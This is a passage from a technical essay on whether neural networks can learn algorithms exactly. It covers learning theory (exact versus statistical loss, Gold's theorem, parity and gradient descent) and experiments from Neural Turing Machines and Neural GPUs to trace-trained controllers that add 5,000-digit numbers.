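Voting does not always reduce errors. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave o4-mini and GPT-5.2 the best strategy for two puzzles and asked for one move per call. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8 per cent at any step. On Checkers Jumping, where two rows of pieces must swap places, most steps had almost no errors, but both models got a few hard steps wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on such steps more likely. If a model picks the right move 40 per cent of the time, that move wins a vote requiring a three-vote lead only 23 per cent of the time.

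By this test, the hard steps look like the result of a wrong rule. But Pushkin and Abbé found that the models often got them right when asked for eight moves in a row, particularly if the sequence began a little earlier in the game. When they combined overlapping sequences of this kind, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 pieces on each side in 76 per cent of runs. When asked for one move at a time, it failed beyond 11 pieces on each side. Different models also had trouble with different steps. The strategy picks a move from the position alone, so a model whose choice depends on where it started is not following that strategy exactly, nor is it consistently following one wrong rule.

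Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, tested 15 models on written arithmetic procedures. Each line defined a new number from two earlier ones, for example *S*₃ = *S*₁ + *S*₂, and the model had to return the last number. The models ranged from 1.5 billion weights to 1.1 trillion (Kimi-K2.5). On average, they got 63 per cent of five-step procedures right and 20 per cent of those with 95 steps. Accuracy also fell by 24 percentage points when lines could refer to results from up to seven steps back. Some replies contained no answer, gave one too early or skipped steps. Models hardly ever corrected a wrong answer after giving it.

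These averages do not give an error rate per step. If every model had the same constant rate, 63 per cent accuracy at five steps would imply about 0.02 per cent at 95, a thousandth of the actual figure. The averages combine models that could follow long procedures with models that did badly even on short ones. Skipping steps also differs from making arithmetic mistakes, because a model that leaves out part of the procedure has stopped executing it, even if all its arithmetic is correct.

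*Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could predict the steps of programs in MicroPy, a small programming language, given the language's source code. Claude could write and run its own code, and it wrote a simulator in Python. It predicted 77.7 per cent of the steps correctly on an addition task and 74.7 per cent on a multiplication task, while a transformer trained specially as a MicroPy interpreter got every step right. Claude's errors came from places where the simulator's rules differed from MicroPy's. More memory or repeated runs of the same simulator would not have helped, because the computer was reliably executing a slightly different algorithm.

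## Can training examples single out an algorithm?

A training example usually pairs an input with the right output and leaves out the steps. Such examples can single out at most a function. The carry rule and the linear unit with two weights of 1 always give the same sums, so no learner can tell from the sums alone which produced the data. The examples may not single out even the function, because any finite set of correct sums also fits countless other functions, as it did with plus and quus. What a learner can achieve depends on how we define success, who chooses the examples, and whether the examples show intermediate steps.

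### Average loss and largest loss

A loss measures how bad an answer is, for instance 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Statistical learning assumes that inputs come from some probability distribution *P* and aims for a small expected loss,

*L*(*P*) = Σ *P*(*x*) · loss(*x*),

which adds up the losses on all inputs *x*, weighted by how probable they are. Exact learning aims for a small value of the largest loss,

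*M* = max loss(*x*),

over all valid inputs. A single wrong answer is enough to make *M* equal to 1.

The largest loss, *M*, is also the highest expected loss under any distribution. An average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers averaged, so no distribution gives more than *M*, and one that puts all its probability on the worst input gives exactly *M*. The tanh formula, for example, has an expected loss of 0 on four-bit sums, about 0.45 on random five-bit sums, and 1 if the only input is 22 + 13.

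In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue that developers of general-purpose AI systems want exact learning but train for statistical learning. Developers cannot know the distribution of future inputs, so they have to consider all possible inputs. In practice they test a model on new benchmarks, add training data wherever it does badly, and repeat. György and colleagues take this cycle as a sign that developers were never really aiming for a small average error.

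### Two rules that almost never disagree

Linear classifiers, which are among the simplest systems that can learn, show how far apart the two standards are. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose that some linear classifier is right on every input. Then any linear classifier that fits *n* random examples has, with probability 1 − δ, an expected loss of at most about

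*d* · log(*n*/δ) / *n*,

up to a constant factor, where *d* is the number of inputs. This holds for every distribution, because an input too rare to turn up in training is also too rare to matter in a test that uses the same distribution.

Suppose the inputs are the bits of two *m*-bit numbers, LEFT and RIGHT. One rule outputs 1 if LEFT is at least as large as RIGHT, and another outputs 1 only if LEFT is larger. Both are linear classifiers that weight each bit of LEFT by its place value (8, 4, 2 or 1 for four-bit numbers) and each bit of RIGHT by minus its place value, so the weighted sum is LEFT − RIGHT. The threshold is 0 for the first rule and 1 for the second. The rules disagree only when the two numbers are equal. If all inputs are equally likely, this happens with probability 1/2ᵐ, which is also the expected loss of a learner that picks the wrong rule.

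| Bits per number | Chance that the rules disagree | Examples needed to escape the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 8 |
| 16 | 1 in 65,536 | 32,768 |
| 32 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 2.1 billion |

The last column follows from a short proof by György and colleagues. If none of the *n* examples contains two equal numbers, both rules give the same data, so the learner reaches the same conclusion under both and is wrong under one. If the rules disagree with probability *p*, such a sample has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − *np*. With fewer than 1/(2*p*) examples, this is more than one half, so the learner fails with probability at least one quarter for at least one of the two rules.

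Addition has rare cases of the same sort. A carry passes through a column only if the column's two digits differ. With random 64-bit numbers, fewer than one sum in 100 million contains a carry that passes through 30 columns in a row. A network that lost such carries would get almost all random sums right but would not compute addition.

### Which learners the bound covers

The bound applies to every possible learner, but it shows only that each fails on one of the two rules. A learner that always answers "at least as large" gets the first rule right without any examples. György and colleagues therefore prove a second bound for symmetric learners, which have no built-in preference between certain alternatives. Swapping all the 0s and 1s in the training answers makes a learner with label symmetry swap its own answers too. Reordering the inputs makes a learner with variable symmetry learn the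 same function with its inputs reordered. Ordinary fully connected networks trained by gradient descent have both symmetries, provided their random starting weights favour neither answer.

These symmetries turn one comparison rule into the other. Exchanging the two numbers changes "LEFT is at least RIGHT" into "RIGHT is at least LEFT", and swapping the answers then gives "LEFT is larger than RIGHT". A symmetric learner is therefore equally likely to fail on either rule. Since it must fail on one of them, it fails on each with a probability of at least one quarter until it has seen enough examples. Transformers lack variable symmetry because they treat positions differently, but they start out treating all tokens alike. Exchanging the tokens 0 and 1 throughout the input reverses the order of any two numbers, which has the same effect on the rule as exchanging the numbers.

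Both bounds assume that the examples are drawn at random. If a teacher chooses them, one pair of equal numbers and its answer is enough to separate the two rules. Dana Angluin's original model of exact learning, from 1988, gives the learner this kind of help by letting it ask for the answer to a particular input, or propose a hypothesis and receive a counterexample if the hypothesis is wrong.

György and colleagues also show that a maximum-margin classifier, which puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, can learn any linear rule on *d* bits exactly from a well-chosen set of at most 2*d* + 2 examples. For two 32-bit numbers, that is at most 130 examples instead of billions. But the right set depends on both the rule and the learner, and György and colleagues expect that the same 130 examples would be of little use for training a network with several layers.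 For powerful learners, the smallest sufficient set is larger and may be infeasible to compute.

### Objections to exactness

György and colleagues answer several objections to making exactness the goal. One is that statistical training keeps improving, and newer models often solve the simple problems on which older ones failed. They concede that this may continue until no embarrassing mistakes are left, or until developers have in effect assembled a teaching set. They reply that even unlikely mistakes are unacceptable in a system that acts on its own and could cause a catastrophe. This is a good reason to want exactness, but it does not show that any other way of training will achieve it.

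It may also be impossible to tell whether a network has learned a rule exactly. For example, there are too many pairs of 32-bit numbers to check them all. György and colleagues suggest that proofs about a network could replace exhaustive tests. They add that a training method can be designed to learn rules exactly, and can succeed, even when nobody can confirm the result.

Others would leave the reasoning to conventional software. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, searches for mathematical proofs in a formal language, so a badly trained network slows the search but cannot make a false proof pass. This works only if the problem is already in formal notation. When a network has to translate it from ordinary language, the translation can be wrong. György and colleagues cite a system from 2025 that correctly translated 76 per cent of problems that resembled its training data and 46 per cent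 of those that did not.

### Gold's theorem

Random sampling is only one obstacle to singling out an algorithm. In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied a learner that eventually sees every input with its correct output and proposes a program after each example. The learner identifies the function in the limit if, after some finite number of examples, its proposals are always correct. It does not have to detect when it has reached that point, and it has no time limit.

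Gold proved that no learner can do this for every computable function. In *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, Papazov and Flammarion (2025) describe his proof as a diagonalization, an argument that builds a counterexample for whichever learner is proposed. Suppose someone offers a learner for all computable functions that turn whole numbers into 0 or 1. An opponent defeats it as follows.

1. The opponent runs a copy of the learner on the examples so far, followed by more and more zeros.
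2. The function that continues with zeros for ever is computable. The learner must therefore, at some point, propose a program that outputs 0 for the next number.
3. The opponent makes the function's value for that number 1, so the proposal is wrong.
4. The opponent goes back to the first step and continues from there.

The learner is wrong about the resulting function infinitely often. Yet the function is computable, because the opponent's procedure computes its values. Some of the proposed programs may never halt, so the opponent has to run a few steps of each in turn to avoid getting stuck on one.

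The theorem concerns a single learner for the whole class of computable functions. It doesn't rule out learning addition, or any other particular function, and a learner with a suitable preference may do so quickly. It also doesn't apply to many narrower classes. Papazov and Flammarion prove that a learner can identify all functions computable in polynomial time, or any class with a similar limit on running time. The learner goes through the possible programs, each paired with a time limit, and keeps the first pair that fits all the examples. Every wrong candidate eventually gives a wrong answer or exceeds its time limit, whereas without limits the learner may get stuck running a program that never halts.

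This method is hopeless in practice because there are about 6 × 10²⁴ Turing machines with five states and three symbols, and the number grows faster than exponentially with the number of states. And because the learner sees only inputs and outputs, it identifies the function but not the algorithm that produced the data.

### Learning from visible steps

Gold's result also does not apply when the data are richer. Papazov and Flammarion show that a learner can identify every computable function in the limit if each example comes with a rough upper bound on the number of steps the computation took. They illustrate this with a robot that types inputs into a terminal and times the replies. The timing provides the bound, which lets the learner reject programs that exceed it.

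A trace gives the learner more than this. Papazov and Flammarion compare the learner to a student watching a teacher at a blackboard. The student sees which symbol the teacher looks at, what she writes and where she moves next, but not what she is thinking. Suppose the teacher adds 1011 and 0110, keeping the carry in her head. She writes 1 under the 1 and 0 in the rightmost column, but 0 under the same digits in the leftmost column. The student can infer that something unseen differs between the two columns and, with enough cases, can work out that one hidden bit accounts for all of them.

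With traces of this kind, a learner can identify every computable function in the limit. The traces also distinguish many algorithms that inputs and outputs alone cannot, because a student can see whether the teacher works through the columns. They don't fully determine how the teacher works internally, since machines with different hidden states can produce the same visible steps.

The amount of data can still be enormous. Gold showed in 1978 that a finite-state machine that only reads a string can be identified from examples whose number and length grow only polynomially with its number of states, if the teacher can use any string. A machine that writes on a tape is harder to identify, because what it reads next depends on what it has written and where it has moved. Many strings therefore never occur, and the examples don't show the rules that would handle them. Papazov and Flammarion prove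 that for such machines no learner can succeed in every case with polynomially many traces of polynomial length.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) describes two machines for binary addition. The correct one has 11 states. The faulty one has 14 and produces exactly the same traces for all numbers of up to three digits, but it stops too early on some longer ones. Even a complete set of short traces therefore fits both machines, so if a learner ends up with the correct one, something besides the traces must favour it, such as a bias towards simplicity.

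### Parity and the gradient

Gradient descent can fail to find the answer even when the data fully determine it. The standard example is parity. Someone secretly picks some of the *d* positions in a string of bits, and the right answer depends on whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even.

There are 2ᵈ possible choices of secret positions, but it takes few examples to identify the right one. Any two choices give different answers on exactly half of all strings, so each random example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong choices. For 50 bits, the chance that any wrong choice remains after 60 random examples is less than one in a thousand. A computer can then find the secret positions quickly by solving a system of linear equations.

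For gradient descent, the difficulty is that the slope of the error hardly depends on the secret. Write the right answer as *h*(*x*), equal to 1 or −1, and the network's output as *N*(*x*). The slope of the mean squared error for a weight *w* is

∂*E*/∂*w* = 2 · average of (*N*(*x*) − *h*(*x*)) · *g*(*x*), where *g*(*x*) = ∂*N*(*x*)/∂*w*.

The secret enters only through the average of *h*(*x*) · *g*(*x*), the correlation between the right answers and *g*. But the different parity functions are uncorrelated with one another, and for such functions the squares of their correlations with *g* cannot add up to more than the average of *g*². Since there are 2ᵈ of them, the mean square is at most

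(average of *g*²) / 2ᵈ.

For 50 bits, the part of the slope that depends on the secret is typically about one 33-millionth of the size of *g*. Distinguishing this signal from the noise would take around 10¹⁵ random examples. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) made this argument well known. The argument concerns an average over all secrets, so a network may still learn some of them, such as those with only one or two positions.

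The search is much smaller if each example also lists the running result after every position. Each entry is then either a copy of the previous entry or the parity of the previous entry and the current bit. A network that predicts the next entry has to find at most two relevant numbers among the 50 bits and the earlier entries. Each step has about 5,000 candidates instead of 10¹⁵, and the argument no longer implies that the gradient is useless.

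Papazov and Flammarion cite a 2024 result by Eran Malach about models that generate one token at a time, choosing each with only a linear function. When trained on suitable chains of thought, these models can learn any computable function on binary inputs of a fixed length. But the guarantee is statistical, so it allows a small average error.

An experiment by György and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained a transformer on small logic problems, with and without the steps of the deduction, and tested it on problems of the same kind and on problems from a different generator. Training with the steps made it much more accurate on both. With that training, it solved 100 per cent of the original kind of problem and 99.9 per cent of the new kind, which is close to exact reasoning but falls short of it.

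Training with the usual loss can also move a network away from an exact solution. Guy Van den Broeck showed in 2023 that if a transformer starts with weights that solve a logic problem exactly, further training on that problem can destroy the solution. György and colleagues explain this with linear classifiers. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, keeps falling as the classifier becomes more confident, even after every answer is right. Training therefore gradually moves the classifier towards the maximum-margin boundary for its examples, which often differs from the true boundary unless the examples are very numerous or well chosen.

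### Guarantees for infinitely wide networks

*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves that networks with two layers of weights, trained by gradient descent, can with high probability learn to carry out binary addition, binary multiplication and other procedures without error. One of these procedures executes a subtract-and-jump instruction much like that of SUBLEQ, and this instruction is enough to run any program that fits in the available memory.

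The training examples are the rules of the algorithm rather than worked sums. To add two binary numbers, the algorithm adds the two digits in every column at the same time, then moves each carry one column to the left. For 1011 + 0110, the first number becomes 1101, with a carry from the second column from the right. That carry is added to the third column, which becomes 0 and produces another carry. The same happens in the fourth column, and the result is 10001. Each training example shows how one part of the state should change, with every other part set to zero. Addition of two 10-bit numbers needs only 40 examples, although there are more than a million pairs to add.

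The proof depends on a theory of very wide networks, known as the neural tangent kernel. As the number of units in the hidden layer goes to infinity, training becomes simple enough to describe with a formula. Networks with different random starting weights still give different outputs for a new input *x*, but the outputs have a normal distribution with mean

μ(*x*) = Θ(*x*, *X*) Θ(*X*, *X*)⁻¹ *Y*.

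*X* and *Y* are the training inputs and answers, and Θ measures the similarity of any two inputs, as determined by how the network responds to training. The mean is therefore a mixture of the training answers, weighted by similarity. Back de Luca and colleagues encode the rules so that no two training inputs overlap, which keeps the rules from interfering with one another. When a new state matches several rules, the mean shows which output bits should be 1. The average output of enough separately trained networks is close to this mean, and rounding removes the remaining error. The rounded output then becomes the input for the next step.

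Each step reproduces the algorithm's next state, so the whole system executes the algorithm. But whoever prepares the training data must already have broken the algorithm into rules, and ordinary software repeats the steps and rounds the results. The theorem therefore shows that gradient descent can store a known program in weights, but not that it can discover one from worked sums. It also describes a limit of infinite width, so it guarantees nothing for a network of a particular finite size. Papazov and colleagues point out that the networks need retraining whenever the memory grows, and that the experiments did not include training on arithmetic because so many networks would have required too much computation.

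Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, extend the method to graphs, which consist of nodes joined by links. Every node uses the same trained networks to update its state and then exchanges messages with its neighbours. The guarantee covers breadth-first search, the Bellman–Ford method for shortest paths, and any other algorithm that works through local messages. It requires limits on memory, message size and the number of links per node. The number of networks to average grows only logarithmically with the number of nodes and rounds. Because the nodes share their rules, a larger graph needs few or no additional training examples. The proof again assumes infinite width, and some of the algorithms also need a fixed limit on the number of nodes.

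### No test length is always enough

Papazov and colleagues prove that no general method can calculate up to what length one must test a trained network to confirm that it imitates an algorithm on all inputs. Their result concerns pairs of machines that read and write on an unbounded grid. No algorithm can take the descriptions of two such machines and return a length *L* such that, if their traces agree on all inputs up to length *L*, they agree on all inputs.

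The proof uses the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can solve for every machine and input: deciding whether the machine eventually halts. For any machine *N* and input *w*, one can construct two testers, A and B. Given a string of length *n*, both testers simulate *N* on *w* for exactly *n* steps, taking the same visible actions. If *N* has not halted by then, A and B finish in the same way. If it has, A writes 0 as its last action and B writes 1.

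The testers agree on every input exactly when *N* never halts on *w*. Suppose an algorithm could calculate a sufficient length *L* for them. We could then run both testers on all strings up to that length, which takes finite time because they always stop. *N* would halt on *w* exactly when they disagreed on one of these strings. We would have solved the halting problem, so the algorithm cannot exist.

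Some comparisons are still possible. If two machines have finitely many states and no external memory, agreement on every input up to a certain length proves that they always agree, and that length is at most the total number of states in the two machines. The carry rule has two states when it receives the digits column by column, one for each value of the carry. If another machine also has two states, agreement on every sequence of up to four columns proves that the two agree on sums of any length.

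A trained recurrent network usually has too many states for this bound to be useful, and if the network can write on an unbounded grid, there may be no computable bound. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) therefore relied on random tests of their trained adders and multipliers. In the 2026 paper, they instead extracted small discrete machines from the trained networks and proved those machines correct for numbers of every length.

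## What happens when networks are trained to learn algorithms?

The theory leaves open whether gradient descent can find the algorithm for a particular task, such as addition, from a practical number of examples. Researchers have tested this many times, usually by training a network on short inputs and testing it on longer ones. They call success on the longer inputs "length generalization". The tanh formula and the lookup table fail such a test almost at once, while the carry rule passes at any length. But a test covers only some of the possible inputs, and some networks with perfect scores failed when other researchers tested them on different ones.

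### Copying with an external memory

Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, connected a network to a memory, a table with one row of numbers per location. The head of an ordinary Turing machine is always at exactly one cell, so a slight change to the weights cannot move it slightly, and gradient descent has no slope to follow. The Neural Turing Machine instead spreads its head over all the locations. It gives each location *i* a share *w*(*i*), with the shares adding up to 1, and reads the mixture

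*r* = Σ *w*(*i*) · *M*(*i*),

where *M*(*i*) is the row at location *i*. Writing changes each row in proportion to its share. The network can aim the head by content, at rows that resemble a given pattern, or shift it along from its last position.

Shifting the head blurs its position. If the network puts a weight of 0.8 on the intended shift and 0.1 on each neighbouring one, a head that was at one location spreads over three. A sharpening step therefore raises each location's weight to a power and rescales the results to add up to 1. Squaring turns 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 into about 0.015, 0.97 and 0.015. This pulls the head back towards a single location, much as a logic gate restores a voltage, but always leaves some weight on the neighbouring locations.

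In the first experiment, the Neural Turing Machine and an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers, both learned to copy sequences of 1 to 20 random eight-bit patterns. The LSTM got rapidly worse beyond 20 patterns, while the Neural Turing Machine copied 30 and 50 with very few mistakes. When given 120, it wrote one pattern twice, so every later pattern came out one place late.

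Graves and colleagues also recorded where the network read and wrote. The network wrote each pattern to the next location, returned to the first location when the input ended, and then read the locations in the same order. They believe that it follows a short program with two loops, one for writing and one for reading. Their evidence comes only from observing the memory, whereas a causal test would alter a stored pattern during a run and check whether the output changes to match. The mistake at 120 patterns is consistent with the proposed program, because a single failure to advance the head would produce it.

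The network failed differently on a second task, which was to copy a sequence a given number of times and then output an end marker. Training included up to ten repetitions. When asked for more, the network went on copying fairly accurately, but after the eleventh repetition it output an end marker every time. Graves and colleagues suspect this happened because they supplied the repetition count as a single number scaled to the training range. Only the copying loop worked outside that range, so a network can execute one part of a procedure and approximate another.

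### A perfect score on random numbers

*Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) introduced the Neural GPU, a strip of cells with no read-write head. The strip is four cells wide, and each cell holds 24 numbers. All the cells update at the same time using the same weights, and each computes its next values from its own and its neighbours' current values. The strip is as long as the input, and the network runs one update per input symbol, so longer inputs get more memory and more time. Cellular automata, which are grids of simple machines that follow one local rule, work in a similar way, and some of them can multiply two *n*-bit numbers in a number of steps proportional to *n*.

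Kaiser and Sutskever trained the network on pairs of binary numbers of up to 20 bits and gave it only the sums or products as answers. The best networks made no mistakes when tested on 2,000-bit numbers. An LSTM with attention got 73 per cent of 25-bit sums right and none at 100 bits. A recurrent network with a stack got 88 per cent right at 100 bits and none at 200.

Each result came from 729 training runs with different settings and random seeds, and usually only a few of the networks could handle 2,000 bits. In *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, Freivalds and Liepins (2017) made training much more dependable. Their version learned binary multiplication in 800 training steps instead of 30,000, and every trained network handled inputs 100 times longer than its training examples with less than 1 per cent error.

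Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, looked for inputs on which the successful networks failed. One network multiplied random decimal numbers of up to 100 digits almost perfectly and correctly multiplied 2 by 2, but could fail when a long row of zeros preceded each 2. Networks also failed on sums in which a carry had to pass through many columns. In a comparison, Papazov and colleagues list the Neural GPU as reliable on such structured inputs only up to 20 bits for addition and 8 bits for multiplication.

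Random tests were unlikely to reveal the problem, because long carries are rare. Even with 2,000-bit numbers, only about one random sum in 2,000 has a carry through 20 columns or more. These sums are no harder than others for the carry rule, since every column uses the same eight rows. A network that fails on them is using some other method, perhaps one that can detect a carry only from a limited distance away.

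### Shortcuts through a sequence of steps

Adding numbers column by column takes only two states, but adding numbers that arrive one after the other, as they did for the Neural GPU, takes memory that grows with the input. The Chomsky hierarchy classifies tasks by the kind of memory they need, from a fixed number of states to a stack or a tape.

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang and colleagues (2022) trained more than 20,000 networks on 15 tasks from these classes. Training sequences had up to 40 symbols and test sequences up to 500. Simple recurrent networks could generalise to longer inputs only on tasks that need a fixed number of states, while LSTMs could also do so on tasks that need a counter. On harder tasks, only networks with a stack or a tape succeeded. Transformers did poorly even on some tasks that need only two states, such as parity. Networks often failed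 on long inputs after fitting the training data perfectly, so a lack of capacity did not explain these failures.

Transformers have particular difficulty here because their number of layers is fixed, while a finite-state machine takes one step for each symbol. Liu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can still reproduce the states of any finite-state machine with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the input's length. For many machines, a constant number of layers is enough.

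Carrying in binary addition shows how this is possible. A column with two 0s cancels an incoming carry, a column with two 1s creates a carry, and any other column passes the incoming carry on. Two neighbouring columns combined also do one of these three things. For 1011 + 0110, the columns from right to left are pass, create, pass and pass. The first pair combines to create and the second to pass, and the two pairs together create a carry, so the last carry is 1. Combining pairs in parallel takes two rounds instead of four, and a million columns would take 20.

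The shortcut is exact, and some electronic adders use it, but it is a different algorithm from the column-by-column rule. Training can also find inexact shortcuts. Liu and colleagues found that transformers learned to imitate many finite-state machines well, but the solutions were brittle on inputs unlike the training data. To compute parity, for instance, an attention layer can add up all the 1s at once. A later layer must then distinguish odd totals from even ones, and it may do this correctly only for totals that were common in training.

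### Transformers and longer numbers

Transformers trained on plain sums and their answers can handle numbers only slightly longer than those they were trained on. Researchers have improved on this by changing how they present the problem, for example by writing the digits in reverse, so that the answer starts with the ones column, or by including intermediate steps. In *Position Coupling*, Cho and colleagues (2024) gave digits in the same column the same position label. Their later *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) extended the approach to multiplication.

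In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reached 100 digits, but the results varied greatly with the random starting weights and the order of the training data. In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to write out each step of a Turing machine, including its internal states. Papazov and colleagues collected the main results in 2026.

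| Work | Task | Training | Test | Answers entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Addition | Up to 40 digits | 100 digits | More than 98% |
| Cho and colleagues | Addition | Up to 30 digits | 200 digits | More than 95% |
| Cho and colleagues, later paper | Multiplication | Up to 10 × 10 digits | Up to 20 × 15 digits | At least 78.5% in the median run |
| Hou and colleagues | Multiplication by a short number | 50 × 1 or 50 × 3 digits | 100 × 1 or 100 × 3 digits | 97% |

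None of these transformers was exact, even at the lengths in the table, and Papazov and colleagues report that accuracy falls quickly as numbers grow longer. The aids also simplify the task, since a transformer that receives the same label for all the digits in a column no longer has to learn which digits belong together.

### Teaching the calls as well as the steps

Other researchers supplied much more of the procedure and got exact results. Reed and de Freitas (2015) designed the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, an LSTM with a library of subprograms for tasks such as adding a column or carrying. At each step, the LSTM receives part of the workspace as input and either calls a subprogram or returns from the current one. It is trained on traces that show every call and return.

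In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) rewrote the teacher's procedures so that each subprogram handles a small part of the problem and calls itself to do the rest. The LSTM starts every call with a fresh internal state, so its behaviour within a call depends on the few symbols it can see, not on the number's length. There are finitely many combinations of these symbols, and if the network acts correctly on all of them, then by induction it is correct on numbers of every length.

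Papazov and colleagues report training a network on 200 addition traces with numbers of at most three digits. The network then added 5,000-digit numbers, and the proofs cover all inputs for addition and several sorting methods. But a trace that marks every call and return already contains the program's structure, so the network only has to learn which call to make in each situation.

Researchers in neural algorithmic reasoning, who train networks to imitate textbook algorithms, often on graphs, have used a related method. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) restricted a network to a finite set of predefined states and trained it on the algorithm's transitions between them. The network scored perfectly in their tests, and because the states were discrete, they could prove the learned procedures correct for any input. The graph networks of Fetrat Qharabagh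 and colleagues also convert their outputs to 0s and 1s before each exchange of messages, because positive and negative values from different neighbours could otherwise mix and produce a wrong message.

### A controller on an unbounded grid

Papazov and colleagues wanted exact results without showing the learner the teacher's internal states or subprograms. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, they trained a small network to control a head on an unbounded grid. At each step, the head reads one cell, writes a symbol there and moves to a neighbouring cell. The grid holds all the data, so the network only needs to store which stage of the procedure it has reached.

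A hand-written program, called the expert, supplies the traces. To add 1011 and 0110, it places a marker under the last digit of 1011. It then goes to the last digit of 0110, erases it, takes it back to the marker and adds it to the digit above, passing any carry to the left. It then moves the marker one column left and fetches the next digit. The number on the left changes from 1011 to 1101 to 10001, which is the sum. As in the blackboard example, a trace shows each symbol read or written and each move, but not the expert's internal state, such as whether the digit it is taking back to the marker is a 0 or a 1.

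The network, a differentiable finite-state transducer or DFST, holds its internal state in a list of numbers *h*. For each symbol *x* that the head can read, it has three trainable tables of weights, A, B and C. After reading *x*, it computes

new *h* = A[*x*] *h*, scores for writing = B[*x*] *h*, scores for moving = C[*x*] *h*,

and then writes the symbol and makes the move with the highest scores. There is no curved function anywhere in the update.

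A two-state machine for carrying shows how such tables can encode rules. Let *h* = (1, 0) stand for a carry of 0 and *h* = (0, 1) for a carry of 1, and let each symbol be a whole column. A turns both lists into (0, 1) for a column with two 1s, turns both into (1, 0) for a column with two 0s, and leaves them unchanged for any other column. The product of two such tables describes what two columns do together, as in the pairwise shortcut. Since the symbols in a training trace are known in advance, a computer can multiply the tables in pairs and train on the whole trace in a few rounds. The trained network has to go step by step when it acts on its own, because its earlier actions determine what it reads next.

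Training uses ordinary gradient descent to adjust the tables so that the network predicts each of the expert's actions. It does not use the curriculum or injected noise that the Neural GPU needed.

### Fifty million correct steps

Papazov and colleagues designed their tests with the Neural GPU's failures in mind. One test used ten random pairs of numbers at each length. A harder test also included every pair in which each number repeats a single digit, such as 999…9 + 999…9. In that sum, the first digit the expert adds starts a carry that runs through the entire number.

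| Task | Trainable numbers | Traces | Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers tested | Runs that passed the harder test at that length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 891 | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 8,227 | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 5,280 | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 162,108 | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

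Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made up of 9s takes 50,070,010 steps, and a run passed only if every symbol and every move was right. The tests fed the network the expert's observations instead of letting it act on its own. This usually makes no difference for a deterministic network, because one that has matched every action so far would have produced the same grid. Papazov and colleagues caution that parallel arithmetic can round numbers differently from step-by-step arithmetic.

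All nine binary addition runs passed the random test at 5,000 digits, so testing only on random numbers would have missed four failures. After 500,000 updates, a GRU, another type of recurrent network with gates, passed the random test at 5,000 digits but could handle only 526 digits in the harder test. It passed both after 900,000 updates. More training did not always help, and a low error on the training traces did not show that the network had learned the procedure.

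Simple recurrent networks and GRUs also passed both tests on binary addition and multiplication, so the success does not depend on the DFST's unusual design. All three can keep track of a state, have an external grid for the data, and learn from traces.

In their 2025 precursor, Papazov and colleagues obtained similar results with 20 traces for binary addition and 225 for decimal addition. Their best networks made no mistakes on binary numbers of up to 3,850 digits and decimal numbers of up to 2,450 digits, where the tests ran out of computer memory. However, they deliberately included short numbers that repeat a single digit in the training data, a pattern on which the Neural GPU had failed. In the 2026 experiments, most of the traces were sampled at random.

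### Learning to run other programs

Papazov and colleagues also trained a universal interpreter, a controller that runs any Turing machine whose rules are written on the grid. Its expert has 15 states. Each row of the grid holds one rule. The letters L, R and S stand for the digits 0, 1 and 2 in state numbers, except that the last letter in the row gives the move. For example, the row (1, blank, L, 0, S, 0, 0, R) means that in state 0, on reading 1, the machine goes to state 2, writes 0 and moves right.

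The controller has three movable bookmarks and can jump to any of them in one step. One marks the head's position on the simulated tape, another marks the rules for the current state, and the third marks the instruction the controller is reading.

A DFST with 4,335 trainable parameters learned this from 75 traces of five programs, on inputs of at most five symbols. It then ran all ten test programs correctly on inputs of 500 symbols, including five programs it had not been trained on, such as ones that reverse or copy a string. The longest run took more than 15 million steps. In two tests the simulated machine also grew, in one case to about 2,000 states.

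The new programs did not require new weights, because a program is data on the grid. An interpreter follows the same limited set of rules for every program, so a few programs may demonstrate most of those rules. Schuurmans and colleagues' language model also simulated a universal machine, but they gave it the complete list of rules, whereas this network had to infer the rules from the expert's visible actions. But DFSTs trained for half as long failed on one or two of the ten programs.

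### Turning the network into a discrete machine

Fifty million correct steps do not prove that later steps will be correct, and no general method can determine when testing has gone on long enough. The trained networks have too many possible states to analyse, so Papazov and colleagues extracted small discrete machines from them in two ways.

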